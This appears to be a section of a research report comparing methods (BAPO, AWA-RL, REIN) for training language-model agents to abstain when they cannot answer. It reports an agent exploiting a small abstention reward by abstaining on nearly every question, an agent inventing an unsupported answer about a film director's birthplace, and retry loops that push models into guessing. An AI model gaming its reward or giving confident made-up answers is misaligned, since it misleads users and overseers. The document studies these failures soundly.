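Rewarding abstention directly has the opposite danger, because writing "I don't know" is much easier than searching. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a reward of just 0.05 for abstaining, without first fine-tuning it on examples of successful searches. It ended up abstaining on 99.9% of questions and got none right. Keeping the reward small gave little protection, probably because GRPO also divides each update by the spread of rewards in the group. If one attempt abstains and the rest are wrong, a reward of 0.05 changes the agent as much as a reward of 1 would.

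BAPO (boundary-aware policy optimization) rewards an agent for abstaining only when the question seems to be beyond it. The agent makes eight attempts at each training question. Each abstention gets a reward of 0.5 if none of the eight attempts is right, and no reward otherwise.

Two safeguards keep the agent searching. Early in training, the abstention reward stays off unless abstentions fall below 5% of responses. It turns on fully once accuracy on a separate set of questions has stopped improving for five training steps. Even then, it stays off for any question on which the eight attempts gave at least four different answers, because Liu and colleagues treat this variety as a sign that the agent is still exploring.

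Both safeguards made a difference in tests on a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model. With neither of them, the model abstained on 35.2% of questions instead of 16.8%, and its right answers fell from 44.8% to 37.8%. With the 5% floor set to zero instead, the model stopped abstaining early in training and never started again, because training can't reward a behaviour that no longer occurs.

The published rates imply that the 7-billion-parameter model trained with BAPO gave about 361 right answers and 260 wrong ones on 725 test questions, and abstained on the other 104. The same model trained only for correctness gave 370 right answers and 355 wrong ones, and never abstained. Training with BAPO therefore led to about 95 fewer wrong answers and 9 fewer right ones.

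One question was about the birthplace of the director of the film *Winds of the Pampas*, which none of the retrieved passages mentioned. A larger agent trained only for correctness noticed this at first. It then decided without evidence that the director was Ralph Pappier, an Argentine filmmaker in the search results, and answered "Shanghai, China". The BAPO agent replied that it didn't know.

Zhang and colleagues replace the yes-or-no label with an estimate of how hard each question is. Their method, AWA-RL (abstention-aware reinforcement learning), first runs an ordinary agent on the training questions to estimate its chance of success p on each, with a minimum of 5%. The basic reward is then:

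reward for abstaining = 1 − p^γ

A right answer still earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The exponent γ, which Zhang and colleagues call the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. Abstaining on a question with a 20% chance of success earns 0.80 when γ = 1 but only 0.28 when γ = 0.2, so a lower γ gives the agent more reason to try.

The reward for abstaining is also adjusted according to how often the agent abstains across a batch of questions. It falls, to as little as −1, if the agent abstains more often than the estimates imply, and rises if the agent abstains too rarely. When training started from a model that had already learned to search, AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 reduced wrong answers from 43.6% to 27.9% of questions, while right answers fell from 55.2% to 52.9%.

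In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used school mathematics problems to train models that have no search tool. Each response contains reasoning, a reflection on whether the draft conclusion is reliable, and a final answer. The reflection earns a point if its assessment of the draft is correct and loses one if it is wrong.

REIN gives an abstention a point if none of sixteen attempts is right and takes a point away if at least one is, which discourages the model from giving up too easily. Right answers also earn a separate, more heavily weighted reward. On MATH-500, the trained model abstained on 3.2% of the easiest problems and 31.8% of the hardest.

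The table compares each method with the same model trained without a reward for abstaining. The REIN figures are averages over four tests of mathematics and common sense.

| Method and model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 51.0% → 49.8% | 49.0% → 35.9% | 0% → 14.3% |
| AWA-RL (γ = 0.2), Qwen2.5-7B | 55.2% → 52.9% | 43.6% → 27.9% | 1.2% → 19.2% |
| REIN, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.2% → 71.5% | 27.8% → 18.9% | 0% → 9.6% |

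Even after this training, the models answered wrongly much more often than they abstained on questions they couldn't solve. REIN's records suggest that the model often had a warning that its draft was wrong. Of 747 wrong drafts, it corrected 82, gave no answer for 210, and still gave a wrong answer for 455. In its reflections, the model endorsed at most 15% of wrong drafts on any of the four tests, so at least 340 of the 455 wrong answers followed a reflection that hadn't endorsed the draft. A program that checked the reflections could have withheld those answers, though it would have withheld some right ones too.

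All the test questions in these studies had answers, so the results show agents giving up on questions they find hard. They don't show whether the agents recognise a question that has no answer in the material. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data is one way to try to teach that, but its effects are hard to predict. When Zhang and colleagues made 30% of the training questions unanswerable, an agent trained from scratch abstained on 52.2% of the answerable test questions, while an agent that had first learned to search abstained on 1.8%.

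### When is a question beyond the agent?

BAPO and REIN label a question as beyond the agent if every attempt in a group is wrong, so the label depends on the size of the group. If each attempt has a chance p of being right, all K attempts in the group fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The table shows how often a question that the agent can sometimes answer would be mislabeled.

| Chance of success per attempt | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 24 attempts |
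|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 29% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 8% |
| 20% | 41% | 17% | 3% | 0.5% |

BAPO starts with eight attempts. In the later stage of training, if all eight are wrong, it samples up to sixteen more, stopping once the agent answers correctly or abstains. Huang and colleagues calculate that after eight failures, the true success rate could be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. That upper limit falls to 17% after sixteen failures and 4.6% after 64. In their experiments, the share of school mathematics problems that got the correct label rose from 78.4% with four attempts to 89.7% with sixteen.

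More attempts make the label more accurate, but they also encourage answering even at very low success rates. Under REIN's abstention reward, abstaining loses points on average once the other fifteen attempts are more likely than not to include a right answer, which happens at a success rate of only about 4.5% per attempt if the attempts are independent. By the rule in the previous section, someone for whom a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good (L = 4) should answer only when the success rate is above 80%.

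AWA-RL has no such cut-off, but its preferred setting also favors guessing. Leaving aside the batch adjustment, a guess earns more than an abstention when its probability of success, p, is greater than 1 − p^γ. That threshold is about 25% with γ = 0.2, which suits an L of about a third, and 50% with γ = 1, which suits an L of 1. The published results show how much the choice of setting depends on L. The scores below are points per 100 questions.

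| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 11.6 | −119.2 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 25.0 | −58.7 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | 29.9 | −17.8 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 21.5 | −60.4 |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 13.3% | 44.1% | 29.3 | −10.6 |

Zhang and colleagues prefer γ = 0.2 because it scores best on their own measure, which combines the share of questions answered correctly with the share of answers that are right. With L = 1, γ = 1 scores higher, but it is barely better than a fixed reward of 0.8, so the estimates of difficulty help mainly when the agent should answer fairly readily. With L = 4, every version scores below a system that always abstains. Where mistakes matter that much, an agent trained this way would still need a judge or a confidence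 threshold.

### How readily current models guess

These experiments used small open models, most of them from 2024. Current commercial models differ greatly in how readily they guess, as GPT-4o's contemporaries did on the Salesforce test set. Artificial Analysis measures this with what it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

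Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) that, of the questions GPT-6.2 Astra didn't answer correctly at maximum effort, it gave a wrong answer to 59%. The October 2026 figure for Gemini 4 Argon was 4%, which means it almost always held back when it didn't know the answer.

A model can have a high hallucination rate and still get few questions wrong. At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.2 fails to answer 21 questions in every hundred correctly and gets about 12 of those wrong, so its hallucination rate is roughly 57%. A model with the same rate that knew only 30% of the answers would get 40% of all questions wrong. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%.

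This denominator suits a retry loop because later attempts go mostly to questions of this kind. But the test measures recall from memory, and an agent with a search tool might behave differently.

Models from the same company can also differ widely. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* (December 2025) reported a rate of 91% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash on an earlier version of the test. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemini 4 Argon were also at opposite ends of the results on SlackBench's abstention tasks, which use workplace messages. This suggests that a model's readiness to guess when answering from memory carries over to some extent when it answers from documents.

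The targets developers choose may explain part of the spread. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, it argued that grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models and the companies that train them to attempt every question. It made an exception for tasks such as writing new software features, where an attempt that may fail can still be useful.

### Trained agents in a retry loop

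No published study appears to have tested an agent trained with BAPO, AWA-RL or REIN in a loop with a judge. A judge that rejects abstentions would probably undo part of the training.

Training makes a guess less likely on each attempt, but the loop retries until the model guesses. Suppose a model guesses on 4% of its attempts at questions it can't answer, and the judge rejects every "I don't know". If the attempts are independent, the model will have guessed at least once on 18% of these questions within five attempts and on 56% within twenty. A model that guesses on 59% of its attempts will have done so on 99% of the questions within five. If a model instead guesses on the same few questions every time, more attempts don't increase the share of questions it guesses on.

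An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how close an agent can come to guessing before it abstains. The question asked how many miles of highway there are in the city where the Yongle emperor greeted a certain person. The agent worked out that the city was Nanjing, but the passages gave only the length of highway per hundred square kilometres. In its reasoning, it considered a total of 338 kilometres, or about 210 miles, before replying that it didn't have enough information. A judge that accepts only a number would reject this response, and on the next attempt the agent might answer "210 miles" and cite a real passage about Nanjing's highways.

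A loop that resumes the earlier conversation could make matters worse by telling the agent that its abstention wasn't acceptable. None of the three training methods exposes the model to such a message, so nobody knows whether a model trained to abstain would still do so after receiving one.

Repeated sampling gives some idea of how much agents could gain by retrying after they abstain. Depending on the test, REIN's model failed all 64 separate attempts at 78–83% of the questions on which it abstained. In a similar check with five attempts, Liu and colleagues found that a version of the 7-billion-parameter agent trained only for correctness also failed on about 77% of the questions where the BAPO version abstained. Roughly a fifth to a quarter of the abstentions may therefore have been premature.

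Suppose a loop retries 100 abstentions, 20 of them premature. At best, it recovers all 20 right answers. If the other 80 all end in guesses and the judge stops half, it also adds 40 wrong answers. Retrying would then be worthwhile only if L were below 0.5. For most uses, it would be better to end the loop when the agent abstains and pass the question to a fallback that can look elsewhere.
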